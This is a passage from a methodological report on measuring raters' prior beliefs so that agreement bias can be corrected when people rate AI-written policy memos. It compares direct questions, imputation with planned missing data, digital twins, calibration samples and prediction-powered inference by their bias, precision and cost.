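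If the twins were well calibrated, even r = 0.04 would be enough to correct the comparison of X and Y, though the standard error of X's corrected lead would rise from 0.06 to about 0.11. With tailored advice, such twins would remove only about 4% of the false lead. But in practice, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, making it about as inaccurate as a poll of ten people. In the running example, an error that size would put support for the charge at 82% or 48% instead of 65%. Even with the correct agreement effect, the corrected comparison would then be wrong by 0.34 points, slightly more than with no correction.

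The errors can also be mainly in one group's answers. On a question about vaccine safety, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by an average of 1.62 scale points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The other two models for which the paper reports errors by party were also less accurate for Republicans. Adjusting the overall average would not fix errors like these, so the evaluator should compare the twins' answers with real ones separately for each group.

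Collecting rich data just to infer one prior makes little sense. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Asking one question about the congestion charge in a separate session would cost much less and measure the prior more directly. Twins are more useful when the data already exist, as in the market-research panels that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes to use, or when the evaluator does not yet know which policies the memos will cover. Even then, a small poll on the charge is worth running because it can correct the twins' average.

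## Asking some raters and estimating the priors of the rest

An evaluator can use a poll on the congestion charge to estimate individual raters' priors as well as to correct an average. If the people polled (the calibration sample) are a random part of the rating panel, their answers show how views on the charge relate to everything else the evaluator knows about the raters. The evaluator can use that relationship to estimate the priors of the raters who weren't asked, whose ratings are therefore unprompted.

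### Leaving questions out on purpose

Survey researchers deliberately left out questions for some respondents long before anyone applied the idea to advice. In a *planned missing data* design, the researcher randomly chooses which questions each person skips, then uses the other answers to make up for the gaps. *Planned Missing Data Designs in Psychological Research* (Graham, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) describes a version with three forms of one questionnaire, which together cover 33% more questions than any one respondent could answer.

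Asking only some raters makes the estimates less precise, and how much less depends on how well the collected answers predict the missing ones. *Planned Missing Data Designs in Educational Psychology Research* (Rhemtulla and Hancock, 2016) cites a simulation in which standard errors grew by only 1.2% when the skipped questions were strongly related to questions that people did answer, but by 32% when the relationships were weak.

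Rhemtulla and Hancock also describe an early use of the design to reduce reactivity. Harel, Stratton and Aseltine tested high school students' knowledge and attitudes about suicide before a prevention programme and three months after it. Control students, who did not take part in the programme, still improved if they had taken the full test at the start, but not if they had answered only a small part of it. Taking the full test also made students more likely to skip the later one (21%, compared with 7% of the others).

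### Himmelstein and Budescu's design

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, applied planned missing data to advice taking. Psychologists usually measure the influence of advice by

weight of advice = (final judgement − prior) / (advice − prior)

In one of their examples, someone gives a baseball team a 75% chance of making the playoffs, hears an adviser put it at 10%, and settles on 25%. The weight on the advice is (25 − 75) / (10 − 75) = 0.77. Most people move much less. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (2022), an earlier poster by the same researchers, puts the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3.

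The formula needs the prior, but Rader and colleagues had found that asking for it changes the final judgement. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore divided both the people and the items:

| | Common items | Withheld items |
|---|---|---|
| Fully asked group | Prior, advice, final judgement | Prior, advice, final judgement |
| Partly asked group | Prior, advice, final judgement | Advice, final judgement |

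The missing priors are those of the partly asked group on the withheld items. *Imputation* means filling such gaps with estimates, and here it starts with a regression fitted to the fully asked group:

withheld priors = α′z + common priors × B + ε

Here z stands for any other predictors, α and B are the coefficients, and ε is the part of a person's priors that the regression cannot predict. Each withheld item has its own equation. Applying the coefficients to the common priors of someone in the partly asked group gives an expected value for each missing prior.

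That expected value is only a best guess, so the model gives each missing prior a normal distribution centered on it, with the same spread as the prediction errors in the fully asked group. The model also allows errors on different items to be correlated, because someone whose estimate for one rich dish is higher than predicted will probably be higher than predicted on another.

Analysts usually handle this uncertainty with *multiple imputation*. They draw a plausible set of priors, analyse them as if they were real, repeat this many times and combine the results. Himmelstein and Budescu instead fit the imputation model and a model of advice taking together, treating each missing prior as another unknown. This *fully Bayesian* approach also uses a person's final judgement to estimate their prior.

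Their model of advice taking has three outcomes. A person may adopt the advice exactly, keep their prior, or settle on a weighted average of the two. When people have stated their priors, those who kept them are easy to identify because their final judgement is identical to their prior. An imputed prior will never match the final judgement exactly, so the model allows the final judgements of people who decline the advice to be near the imputed value. It also predicts the final judgement instead of the weight of advice, which is sensible because the weight is very sensitive to errors in the prior. If the baseball fan's prior had been 20% instead of 75%, the same advice and final judgement would give a weight of −0.5.

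### What random assignment guarantees

Imputation gives biased results if a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself. This can easily happen when raters choose whether to answer. If opponents of the congestion charge expect disapproval and skip the question, the people who answer it are unusually supportive, and a model fitted to them will overestimate support among the rest.

Assigning raters to the groups by lot rules this out. Apart from chance differences, the partly asked group then has the same spread of priors as the fully asked group, and the same correlations between priors on different items. Rhemtulla and Hancock warn that researchers must randomise individual students, not whole classes. An evaluator should likewise randomise individual raters, not cities or recruitment days.

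As in the four-group test, random assignment lets researchers measure reactivity, though it does not prevent it. Here, they compare the groups' final judgements on the withheld items. *Routinely randomize potential sources of measurement reactivity* (2021) recommends building such comparisons into ordinary studies. It used randomly skipped questions to look for reactivity in repeated surveys of the same people, and found less bias in answers to individual questions than earlier work had reported.

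Strictly, the model estimates the answer a rater would have given if asked. If the rater has never thought about the congestion charge, the question would have created that opinion. Such raters lower the estimated agreement effect, as they should, because they have no prior to influence their unprompted ratings.

### The simulations and the two experiments

Himmelstein and Budescu first tested the method on simulated people whose priors they knew. They generated priors, advice and final judgements, deleted the priors of a third of the people on some items, and checked whether the model could recover how people had used the advice. People declined the advice about 47.5% of the time in one version, as people who have stated a prior often do, and about 2.5% of the time in the other. The researchers also varied the number of people and items, the share of items withheld and how closely the priors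 were related.

In simulations, the method reliably recovered the overall pattern of advice taking. This check was necessary but easy to pass, because the simulated final judgements followed the same three-outcome model that the analysis assumed. A normal distribution also describes opinions on a congestion charge less well than it describes calorie estimates, because those opinions tend to fall on two sides.

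The first experiment used pictures of 40 recipes from Blue Apron, a meal-kit company. People estimated the calories in each dish with the help of advice. The fully asked group had 196 people and the partly asked group had 148. Another 52 people gave no priors, which let the researchers check whether answering about the common recipes had changed how the partly asked group treated the withheld ones.

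People who had not stated a prior took advice more often and gave it more weight. Asking for a first estimate seems to be part of the reason so many people keep it. Rader and colleagues had found the opposite, that people who were not asked for a prior adjusted away from the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that people in those earlier studies trusted their own knowledge more than people trust their knowledge of calories. If so, a rater who drives into the city every day may behave more like Rader's participants when a memo discusses traffic.

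In the second experiment, which Himmelstein (2023) describes in *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief*, people gave probabilities for upcoming baseball games. Asking for a prior again made a clear difference, but the existing model of advice taking fitted the results poorly. By 2026, Himmelstein and Budescu had concluded, in *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, that not asking for a prior led to a hidden confirmation bias and made the forecasts less accurate. The bias is hidden because it appears only once the missing priors have been estimated, so the evidence for it depends on those estimates being right. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is firmer, because the forecasts could be checked against the results of the games.

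This matters for rating because the agreement effect measures something close to confirmation bias. The persuasion experiments suggested that a direct question might make the agreement effect larger by committing raters to the views they state. The forecasting result suggests that it might make the effect smaller, perhaps because people who have written down a view are more aware of it when they weigh the advice. Although forecasting a game differs from rating a memo, the evaluator can't assume that a direct question exaggerates the agreement effect.

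### Imputing views on a congestion charge

To use the design for memos X and Y, the evaluator gives everyone a questionnaire on local policy but asks only a random calibration sample about the congestion charge. Suppose half the panel wants higher parking fees. In the calibration sample, 85% of those people support the charge, compared with 45% of the others. The evaluator then assigns each rater who wasn't asked about the charge a prior of 0.85 if they want higher parking fees and 0.45 if they don't.

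As with district averages, the remaining error is Berkson error, so the correction removes the whole false gap. The agreement effect is harder to estimate precisely, though, because parking views explain only 18% of the variation in views on the charge. With 1,000 ratings per memo, its standard error is about 0.15 points.

It would be a mistake to draw a random "for" or "against" for each rater from these probabilities and treat it as the rater's actual prior. A draw that ignores the rating is no better than a single proxy's answer. The estimated agreement effect would be 0.18, and the correction would remove only 0.05 of the 0.30 points. Repeating the draws a hundred times would not help, because every set would have the same bias.

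Analysts normally solve this by including the outcome, here the rating, in the imputation model. But only people who answered a direct question have both a stated prior and a rating, and the question may have distorted their ratings. The fully Bayesian approach avoids the problem by estimating the agreement effect from unprompted ratings at the same time as the missing priors. Suppose ratings of memo X scatter with a standard deviation of 1.3 around 5 for supporters and 4 for opponents. If a rater has an estimated 45% chance of supporting the charge, giving X a 6 raises that estimate to 67%, and giving it a 3 lowers it to 25%.

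Using the probabilities directly is simpler and works just as well for comparing X and Y. The joint model is more useful when the evaluator wants to know how people differ, such as what share of raters ignore their priors altogether. The answer then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise, especially if the other questions predict the prior poorly.

It is hard to choose which questions to ask everyone. Views on parking fees predict views on a congestion charge better than views on most other subjects do, but asking about parking fees just before the rating also brings traffic to mind. Himmelstein distinguishes between designs that predict a prior from other priors of the same kind and designs that predict it from a separate class of variables. *Causal Inference in the Absence of Direct Measurement Using Planned Missing Data* uses the second design, recovering priors from variables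 that correlate with them strongly enough but do not measure them. For the memos, these variables could be how a rater travels to work and how often they go into the centre, ideally recorded when they joined the panel.

An evaluator with memos on many policies doesn't need a separate calibration group. Each rater can state a view on every policy except those whose memos they will rate. For example, people who rate memos on the charge help to calibrate the questions on school meals, and vice versa. But nobody then rates a memo after being asked directly about its policy, so the evaluator can no longer measure reactivity.

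### Correcting other predictions with a calibration sample

The prediction can also come from a voting record, a text classifier or a digital twin. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, explain why such predictions need to be checked against true values. Without that check, researchers can't assess the model's errors, and seemingly harmless choices, such as the model or prompt, can greatly change the final estimates.

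*Regression calibration* is the simplest correction. It replaces each prediction with the average true prior of the people who were given that prediction, just as 0.88 and 0.32 replaced the labels of the text classifier with 80% accuracy. People in the calibration sample don't need to rate anything, but the method assumes that, among people with the same true prior, the prediction's errors are unrelated to the rating.

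*Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates* (Fong and Tyler, 2021) addresses the same problem, in which researchers know a variable's true value for some observations and predict it for the rest. Their estimator combines an ordinary regression among people whose true values are known with a calibrated regression among everyone else, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. It makes the same assumption about errors, but their online appendix includes a test of it. In the memo example, the test would check whether the classifier's label still helps predict ratings among people whose true priors are known. If it does, the label is probably picking up something else, such as leniency.

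Other methods do not need this assumption. Egami and colleagues, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), found that even labels with 80 to 90% accuracy can produce substantial bias. Their solution, *design-based supervised learning*, relies on the researcher choosing at random whose true value to collect, with a known probability. For agreement it gives

corrected agreement = predicted agreement + (true agreement − predicted agreement) / probability of asking

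The last term applies only to people in the calibration sample. Suppose the evaluator asks one rater in ten. A reader of memo X whom the classifier labels a supporter counts as 1 if the evaluator doesn't ask them. If the evaluator asks and finds that they oppose the charge, they count as 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9, because this one mistake also represents similar mistakes among the people the evaluator didn't ask. Such values look absurd for individuals, but their average is right however poor the classifier is.

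The original method was for predicted outcomes, but according to the lecture notes *LLMs for Social Science*, it also works when the predicted variable is used as a predictor. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a similar method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It runs the analysis on a large set of predictions, then subtracts the error found in a small set with true values. This method is already used in AI evaluation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with direct corrections for misclassification when a language model grades answers and people check some of the grades.

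In that setting, the human rating is the truth. Here the human rating is what needs correcting, and the prediction is one of the variables that explains it. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover this case with an estimator called *predict-then-debias*:

estimate = result from predictions in the large sample + (result from true values − result from predictions, both in the calibration sample)

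With the 80% classifier, the agreement effect is 0.56 in the large sample. In the calibration sample, it is 1.00 with true priors and 0.56 with the classifier's labels. The estimate is therefore 0.56 + (1.00 − 0.56) = 1.00.

Kluger and colleagues tested predict-then-debias on house prices, which they regressed on income, road density and the brightness of lights at night. In each of 10,000 simulations, 1,500 of 40,000 observations had true values for every variable, and the rest had predictions of lights and roads from satellite images. Treating the predictions as true values consistently overestimated the effect of the lights. Estimates from only the 1,500 complete observations varied widely, while those from predict-then-debias were approximately unbiased and varied less. They also cite experiments in which 95% intervals from multiple imputation contained the true value less than 80% of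 the time.

### Why a direct question is a problem for these methods

Asking raters about a congestion charge may change their ratings. The house-price example avoids this problem because measuring how bright a district is at night does not change the price of its houses.

| Method | What the calibration sample must provide | Assumes errors are unrelated to the rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression calibration | Prior, prediction | Yes |
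| Fully Bayesian imputation | Prior, answers used for prediction | Yes |
| Fong and Tyler's estimator | Prior, prediction, normal rating | Yes |
| Design-based supervised learning | Prior, prediction, normal rating | No |
| Predict-then-debias | Prior, prediction, normal rating | No |

The methods that assume the least about errors are therefore the ones that a direct question can bias. Suppose asking raises the agreement effect from 1 to 1.2 points. In the calibration sample, the effect is 1.20 with true priors and 0.68 with the classifier's labels. Adding that difference to the 0.56 from the large sample gives about 1.09. Slightly less than half of the distortion remains in the estimate, and the share would be larger with a worse classifier.

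The comparison of memos is less affected. The classifier's uncorrected labels put memo X ahead by 0.20 points. Predict-then-debias would put memo Y ahead by 0.04, a clear improvement. But if the question multiplied the agreement effect by 2.2, as it did the effect of McDonald and Hanmer's drug-price argument, the corrected result would put memo Y ahead by 0.24, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected result.

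### A calibration sample from a separate session

If the people in the calibration sample state their priors some weeks before rating, their ratings should be close to unprompted, and the evaluator can use every method in the table. Holding this earlier session for only part of the panel is much cheaper than holding it for everyone. Suppose the evaluator wants 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from people with known priors. If 45% of people return, as in the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, the first session needs about 445 people. At $3 each, it costs about $1,300, compared with about $13,500 for the whole panel.

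Alone, 200 ratings would give a standard error of about 0.19 points for memo X's corrected lead. Adding the other 1,800 ratings and the 80% classifier through predict-then-debias reduces it to about 0.10. This gain is large because the same ratings enter both calculations in the calibration sample, so most of their noise cancels. With known priors for all 2,000 raters, the standard error would be about 0.06.

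The estimate of the agreement effect itself gains much less precision. Kluger and colleagues show that, with the best weighting, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the share of raters without true values multiplied by the squared correlation between the two versions of the estimate. If nine tenths of raters have only a prediction and the correlation is 0.6, the variance falls by 32% and the standard error by 18%.

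Dropout weakens the guarantee, because these methods require knowing each person's chance of entering the calibration sample. The evaluator chooses at random whom to invite, but people decide whether to return. Those who return know more about politics on average, and a classifier may be more accurate on their posts. Weighting the people who return to match the panel on education, past participation and similar records helps if those records capture the differences that matter. The evaluator must also allow for people changing their minds between the sessions.

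### Asking people who never rate

The other solution is to use separate people for calibration and for rating. Like proxy raters, members of the calibration sample state their priors but do not rate a memo, so the question cannot distort a rating. Researchers use this sample only to estimate the relationship between priors and predictions, which they then apply to the raters.

In the parking example, with 400 such people, uncertainty about the figures of 85% and 45% adds about 0.06 points to the standard error of X's corrected lead, about as much as the noise in 1,000 ratings per memo. With 1,600 people, it adds about 0.03 points.

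This approach is particularly useful for tailored advice. The correction is the agreement effect multiplied by the difference in average agreement between two advisers, and that difference doesn't depend on ratings. To measure it, the evaluator can let each adviser choose a memo for every member of the calibration sample, then ask each member which side they favour. In the earlier example, the adviser and the evaluator used classifiers that made identical mistakes, so the evaluator believed that all readers agreed with the tailored advice. The calibration sample would show that only 80% did. With the correct agreement effect of 1 point, the evaluator would then subtract 0.30 points more from the tailored adviser's score than from the fixed one's, which would exactly remove the tailored adviser's false lead.

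The relationship must be the same in both samples, and it isn't obvious which one that is. Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, study the question for satellite images that stand in for a missing outcome, such as whether farmers have burned their crops. Because burning a field changes how it looks in the image, the appearance of burned and unburned fields should carry over from one region to another. The probability that a dark field has burned may not, because it also depends on how common fires are. The usual practice is to carry over that probability, and they show that this can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

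What raters write resembles the satellite image, since people write as they do because of what they believe. Suppose 65% of the calibration sample supports the charge but only 50% of the raters do, and the classifier is right about 80% of each camp in both samples. There is no false gap to remove, because the panel is evenly split. An evaluator who carried over the probabilities of 0.88 and 0.32 would estimate that 60% of the raters support the charge, subtract 0.21 points too much from X's lead and put memo Y ahead. Carrying over the 80% accuracy instead works. The classifier labels half the raters as supporters, so

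true share = (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50

The correct probabilities are then 0.80 and 0.20, and the correction is zero.

The reverse is more plausible for a cause of opinion, such as driving to work. If the raters include more drivers than the calibration sample, support among drivers may well be the same in both, but the share of supporters who drive will differ. Most records contain both kinds of information, so it is safest to draw both samples at random from the same panel, so that both relationships differ between the samples only by chance.

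When separate samples provide the priors and the ratings, the evaluator has to assume that errors in the predicted priors are unrelated to the ratings. The evaluator can test this assumption with a small group that states its priors in a separate session and rates the memos later. The larger group that never rates still supplies most of the precision.

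## When an indirect measure is worth its error

An evaluator may want raters' priors to correct a particular set of ratings, so that the comparison of memos X and Y depends only on their quality. Another reason is to learn how large the agreement effect is in unprompted ratings, such as those people give a chatbot's answers in everyday use. Asking raters directly about their priors does much less harm to the first aim than to the second.

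*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) shows the difference in an experiment on AI advisers that sometimes decline to answer. Participants made eight financial decisions. In the first six, the researchers varied whether the adviser gave advice or only the message "No advice available", and in the last two they measured whether people accepted its advice. Before each message, participants made an initial choice and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the decision again with that choice filled in. Comparing the groups is fair as long as this procedure affected them all equally. But ordinary users, who haven't just recorded a choice, may accept advice more or less often than any of the groups did.

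### Correcting one set of ratings

A change in the agreement effect distorts the comparison of X and Y only if the change differs between the two camps, and the distortion is half that difference. If a direct question raised the effect by 20% among supporters and did not change it among opponents, the error would be 0.10 points.

A direct question can also change how well raters tell good advice from bad. Suppose memo Y is 0.50 points better, but raters who have just stated an opinion pay more attention to which side a memo takes and less to its evidence. If they notice only 80% of the difference, Y leads by 0.40 in the corrected ratings. Adjusting for agreement can't recover the other 0.10, because both camps underrate Y's advantage equally.

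This error does less harm than leftover agreement. Y still has the higher score, but the evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many ratings to be equally sure of it. If 0.11 points of agreement remain in X's favor, X can score higher than a memo that is slightly better.

Asking raters for their prior beliefs might also make them more discerning. In the baseball experiment, people who had stated a prior made more accurate forecasts than people who had not. More discerning raters would help an evaluator who only wants to find the better memo, but their scores would exaggerate how much ordinary readers notice the difference.

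An evaluator can test for such a change without knowing anybody's prior by adding serious errors to a copy of memo X and randomly assigning each rater one of the two versions. Both versions recommend the congestion charge, so the gap between their ratings reflects only quality. Half the readers of each version answer a direct question before rating. If the errors lower the memo's rating by 2 points, about 330 ratings in each of the four groups give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in that gap.

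### The designs compared on memos X and Y

The table applies each design to the running example, with 1,000 ratings per memo. The inputs in the second column are assumptions, and a real panel could have better or worse ones. The standard error is for X's corrected lead. Costs exclude the cost of the ratings and are based on about $3 per survey response.

| Design | Assumed input | Points left of 0.30 | Standard error | What must be true | Extra cost |
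|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 0.30 | 0.06 | Harmless only if the panel is evenly split | None |
| Direct question just before | Same reactivity in both camps | 0 | 0.06 | Raters judge quality as usual | One question |
| Question just after | Each memo converts a fifth of those who disagreed | 0.09 | 0.06 | Memos change few minds | One question |
| Separate session | 10% of priors misrecorded | 0.11 | 0.06 | Overall support stays the same | $13,500 |
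| Past votes, as probabilities | Eight votes per rater | 0 | 0.11 | Probabilities fit this panel | $1,200 |
| Writing, as labels | 80% of labels correct | 0.20 | 0.06 | Every rater has written about the charge | A few dollars |
| Proxy raters | 20 per group; groups explain 20% of variation | 0.05 | 0.07 | Groups differ only in their priors | $3,000 |
| Some raters asked in a separate session | One in ten asked; classifier 80% correct for all | 0 | 0.10 | People who return are typical | $1,300 |

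For past votes, the calculation uses the earlier ideal-point example, in which eight votes explain only about 8% of the variation in views on the charge. This measure costs as much as a 400-person calibration sample, and the sampling error from that sample is part of the 0.11.

The evaluator can compare designs by their typical error, calculated by squaring the remaining gap and the standard error, adding the squares and taking the square root. The typical error is 0.06 points for the direct question, 0.09 for proxies, 0.10 for asking some raters and 0.13 for the separate session. So a design that leaves a small bias can be slightly better than one that leaves none.

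Two of the larger biases are also easy to remove. Asking some people the question again removes the bias that remains when beliefs are measured in a separate session, and leaves the standard error at about 0.06. Using a 400-person calibration sample to convert the classifier's labels into probabilities removes the classifier's bias, but raises the standard error to about 0.08.

For a single comparison of X and Y, then, a direct question is hard to improve on. It leaves more bias than proxies only if the two camps' agreement effects differ by more than 0.10 points, and more than the uncorrected separate session only if they differ by more than about 0.23.

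### Measuring the agreement effect in unprompted ratings

For the second aim, any change in the agreement effect is an error, even if it is the same in both camps. Let *d* be the proportion by which asking changes the effect, and let *L* be the reliability of an indirect measure with classical error. If asking strengthens the effect, the estimates are

direct estimate = (1 + d) × true effect

indirect estimate = L × true effect

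If asking weakens the effect, the first line has 1 − d instead. Either way, the direct estimate misses by a proportion d and the indirect one by 1 − L. The indirect measure therefore has the smaller bias if

1 − L < d

The persuasion experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggest a d of about 0.2, so an uncorrected indirect measure needs a reliability above 0.8. One policy question asked two months earlier has a reliability of 0.55 to 0.6, which is too low. Averaging three questions gives 0.79, which is almost enough, and averaging five gives 0.86.

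A shorter interval may help. Park and colleagues gave people the same social survey twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.76 on questions with ordered answers and 0.88 on yes-or-no questions, so only the yes-or-no questions exceeded 0.8. Both correlations may be lower for opinions about a congestion charge, because the survey also covers religion and family life, where opinions are probably more settled.

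If the question multiplied the agreement effect by 2.2, as it did the effect of the drug-price argument, d would be 1.2, and the estimate would be 120% too large. Any indirect measure would then be less biased. Even a list of random numbers would be, because it would give an estimate of zero, which is off by 100%. This is a reason to distrust the direct question in such a case, but not a reason to use random numbers.

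The rule also assumes that raters answer the direct question perfectly. Suppose one in ten ticks the wrong side, which alone would reduce the estimate to 0.77 of the true effect. The estimate rises to 0.93 if asking strengthens the effect by 20%, because the two errors partly cancel, and falls to 0.62 if asking weakens it by 20%. The evidence on which way a direct question shifts ratings is mixed, so an evaluator can't count on the errors cancelling.

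Correcting for reliability makes the indirect measure much more competitive. If the true reliability is 0.6 and d is 0.2, dividing by any assumed reliability between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves less bias than asking directly.

Choosing a value for d is harder, since nobody seems to have measured it for ratings of advice. When raters simply approve or disapprove, *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) offers one way to put an upper limit on d, by assuming a limit on the share of verdicts that the question changes. Suppose the true effect is 30 percentage points. If the question changes at most 6% of verdicts in each camp, all in the same direction, d is at most 0.2. Many evaluators will find it easier to judge whether 6% is plausible than to guess d directly.

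### How the number of raters changes the choice

With few raters, chance can matter more than bias. The next table shows the typical error in the estimated agreement effect, combining bias and standard error as before. The true effect is 1 point, and the direct question changes it by 20%. The corrected columns assume that the evaluator knows the reliability or the group averages exactly.

| Raters in total | Direct question | Individual score, L = 0.6, uncorrected | Individual score, L = 0.6, corrected | Group averages explaining 20% of variation |
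|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With 100 raters, the direct question is the best choice by a small margin. With 10,000, it is five times as inaccurate as the corrected score and three times as inaccurate as the group averages. The uncorrected score is less accurate than the direct question at any number of raters, because adding raters does not reduce its bias of 0.40.

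The point at which a corrected measure overtakes the direct question is

raters needed = (indirect variance per rater − direct variance per rater) / (d × effect)²

The variance per rater (the squared standard error times the number of raters) is about 13.0 for the corrected score and 7.4 for the direct question, so the corrected score becomes better than the direct question above 5.6 / 0.04 = 140 raters. Group averages need about 840 raters if groups explain 20% of the variation in priors, and about 4,000 if they explain 5%. Halving d quadruples all these rater counts. If asking changes the effect by only 10%, the corrected score needs about 560 raters.

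A large sample also makes a biased result look more trustworthy. With 10,000 raters, the direct question would give an estimate of 1.20 with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.15 to 1.25, which excludes the true value of 1. The interval narrows around the wrong value as the sample grows, a problem Liu and Zhang also describe in experiments where each person answers twice. They found that many published conclusions would hold under a plausible distortion. However, it takes a larger distortion to reverse an effect's direction than to spoil an estimate of its size.

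These comparisons give every design the same number of raters, which favors the separate session. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the precision researchers expect from a better design depends on the sample staying the same size. Suppose a rating and a response to the first survey each cost $3, and 45% of people return. Each rating with a prior from a separate session then costs about $9.70, so $6,000 buys about 620 of these, compared with 2,000 ratings with a direct question.

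The separate session is still better for the second aim at that budget, with a typical error of 0.15 compared with 0.21. The two designs have the same typical error at about $2,600, which pays for roughly 870 raters with a direct question or 270 with a separate session. For comparing X and Y, the direct question may have no bias, so the separate session may bring no benefit, and its smaller sample raises the standard error of X's lead from 0.06 to about 0.10.

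### The ranking for tailored advice

Tailored advice changes the ranking because the evaluator then needs to know which individuals agree. In the earlier example with an evenly split panel, an adviser who knows every rater's prior has a false lead of 0.50 points over one who sends everyone the same memo. The designs leave the following amounts of that false lead, given the same assumed inputs as before and an agreement effect estimated from readers of the fixed memo.

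| Design | Points left of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| Direct question just before | 0 |
| Some raters asked in a separate session | 0 |
| Question just after | 0.17 |
| Separate session, 10% of priors misrecorded | 0.18 |
| Writing, 80% of labels correct | 0.32 |
| Proxy raters | 0.42 |
| Past votes, as probabilities | 0.46 |

Proxies and past votes removed all or nearly all of the false gap between X and Y, but they are now the worst options. The separate session is much better, and repeating the question for some people removes the session's remaining error, as before.

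An adviser with less information can be easier to correct for. Suppose the tailored adviser relies on the same 80% classifier as the evaluator. Its readers give an average of 4.8, because 80% of them actually agree. Among the fixed memo's readers, those the classifier labels as agreeing also average 4.8, and the others average 4.2, so the evaluator estimates an effect of 0.6. The classifier labels all of the tailored adviser's readers as agreeing, compared with half of the fixed memo's readers, so the correction is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 points, which exactly equals the false lead.

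The evaluator would do worse here by using the true agreement effect of 1 point, which would subtract 0.50. So the best estimate for the second aim is not always the right one for the first.

### Studies that compare designs

The study by Park and colleagues comes closest to a full comparison, because most of the kinds of information it used to predict people's survey answers resemble one of the designs above. The last column shows how far each source moves accuracy from the level of guessing the most common answer towards the level of people's own repeated answers.

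| Source of the prediction | Similar design | Exact matches | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | Panel average | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | Proxy raters | 60.4% | 5% |
| Answers to other questions | Past votes | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | Writing | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other answers, with a model trained on other people's answers to the same question | Asking some raters | 75.2% | 79% |
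| Own answer two weeks apart | Separate session | 79.5% | 100% |

The order supports asking everyone directly in a separate session where possible, and asking at least some people where it isn't. But a calibration sample can't make up for weak information about each person. When Park and colleagues trained the same model on other people's answers but gave it only the demographics of the person it was predicting, it matched 62.2% of answers. They trained each version on about four fifths of the participants, far more than the one in ten assumed above.

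A long interview is less important. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript only reduced accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that raters don't need to have written very much. But the predictions exaggerated how closely people's attitudes follow their ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.38 in predictions from interviews and surveys, but 0.26 in people's real answers. An evaluator who used such predictions without calibration would probably miss some raters who disagree with their own side about the charge.

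The study has no ratings of advice, so it shows how well each source measures a prior but not how much a direct question changes a rating. Himmelstein and Budescu compared asking with imputation and with not asking, but they assigned different people to each condition and measured calorie estimates.

More directly relevant evidence comes from Sheagley and Clifford, who found that experiments give similar results whether researchers measure people's characteristics just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. Blackwell and colleagues warn against treating this finding as proof that future studies are safe, and cite evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks. If so, the earlier survey could have influenced people too, so similar results would not show that either set was undistorted.

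Two other studies compared asking before with asking after. Albertson and Jessee found that the position of questions about racial resentment made little difference in a question-wording experiment. *Where to place sensitive questions* found that measures of prejudice changed little with position, and suggests that asking first may be best. Racial attitudes are probably harder to shift in one session than a rater's view of a congestion charge just after reading arguments about it in a memo, so these results are only weak evidence on whether a prior can be measured accurately after the rating.

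No published study appears to compare all the designs on the same raters, and none of these comparisons used ratings of AI advice. An evaluator could start by asking everyone about the charge in a separate session, then asking a random half again just before they rate. The evaluator would sort the raters in both halves by their first-session answers. Errors in those answers shrink the estimated agreement effect by the same proportion in each half, so dividing the estimate for the half asked again by the estimate for the other half gives 1 + d, even if the reliability is unknown. Any lasting influence of the first session would affect both halves, so this d covers only the additional effect of asking just before the rating.

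With a reliability of 0.6, detecting a d of 0.2 would take about 5,000 raters in each half, or 10,000 in total. The four-group test would need about 60,000. The same raters' votes and posts, and proxies recruited to match the raters, could provide the other estimates for comparison.
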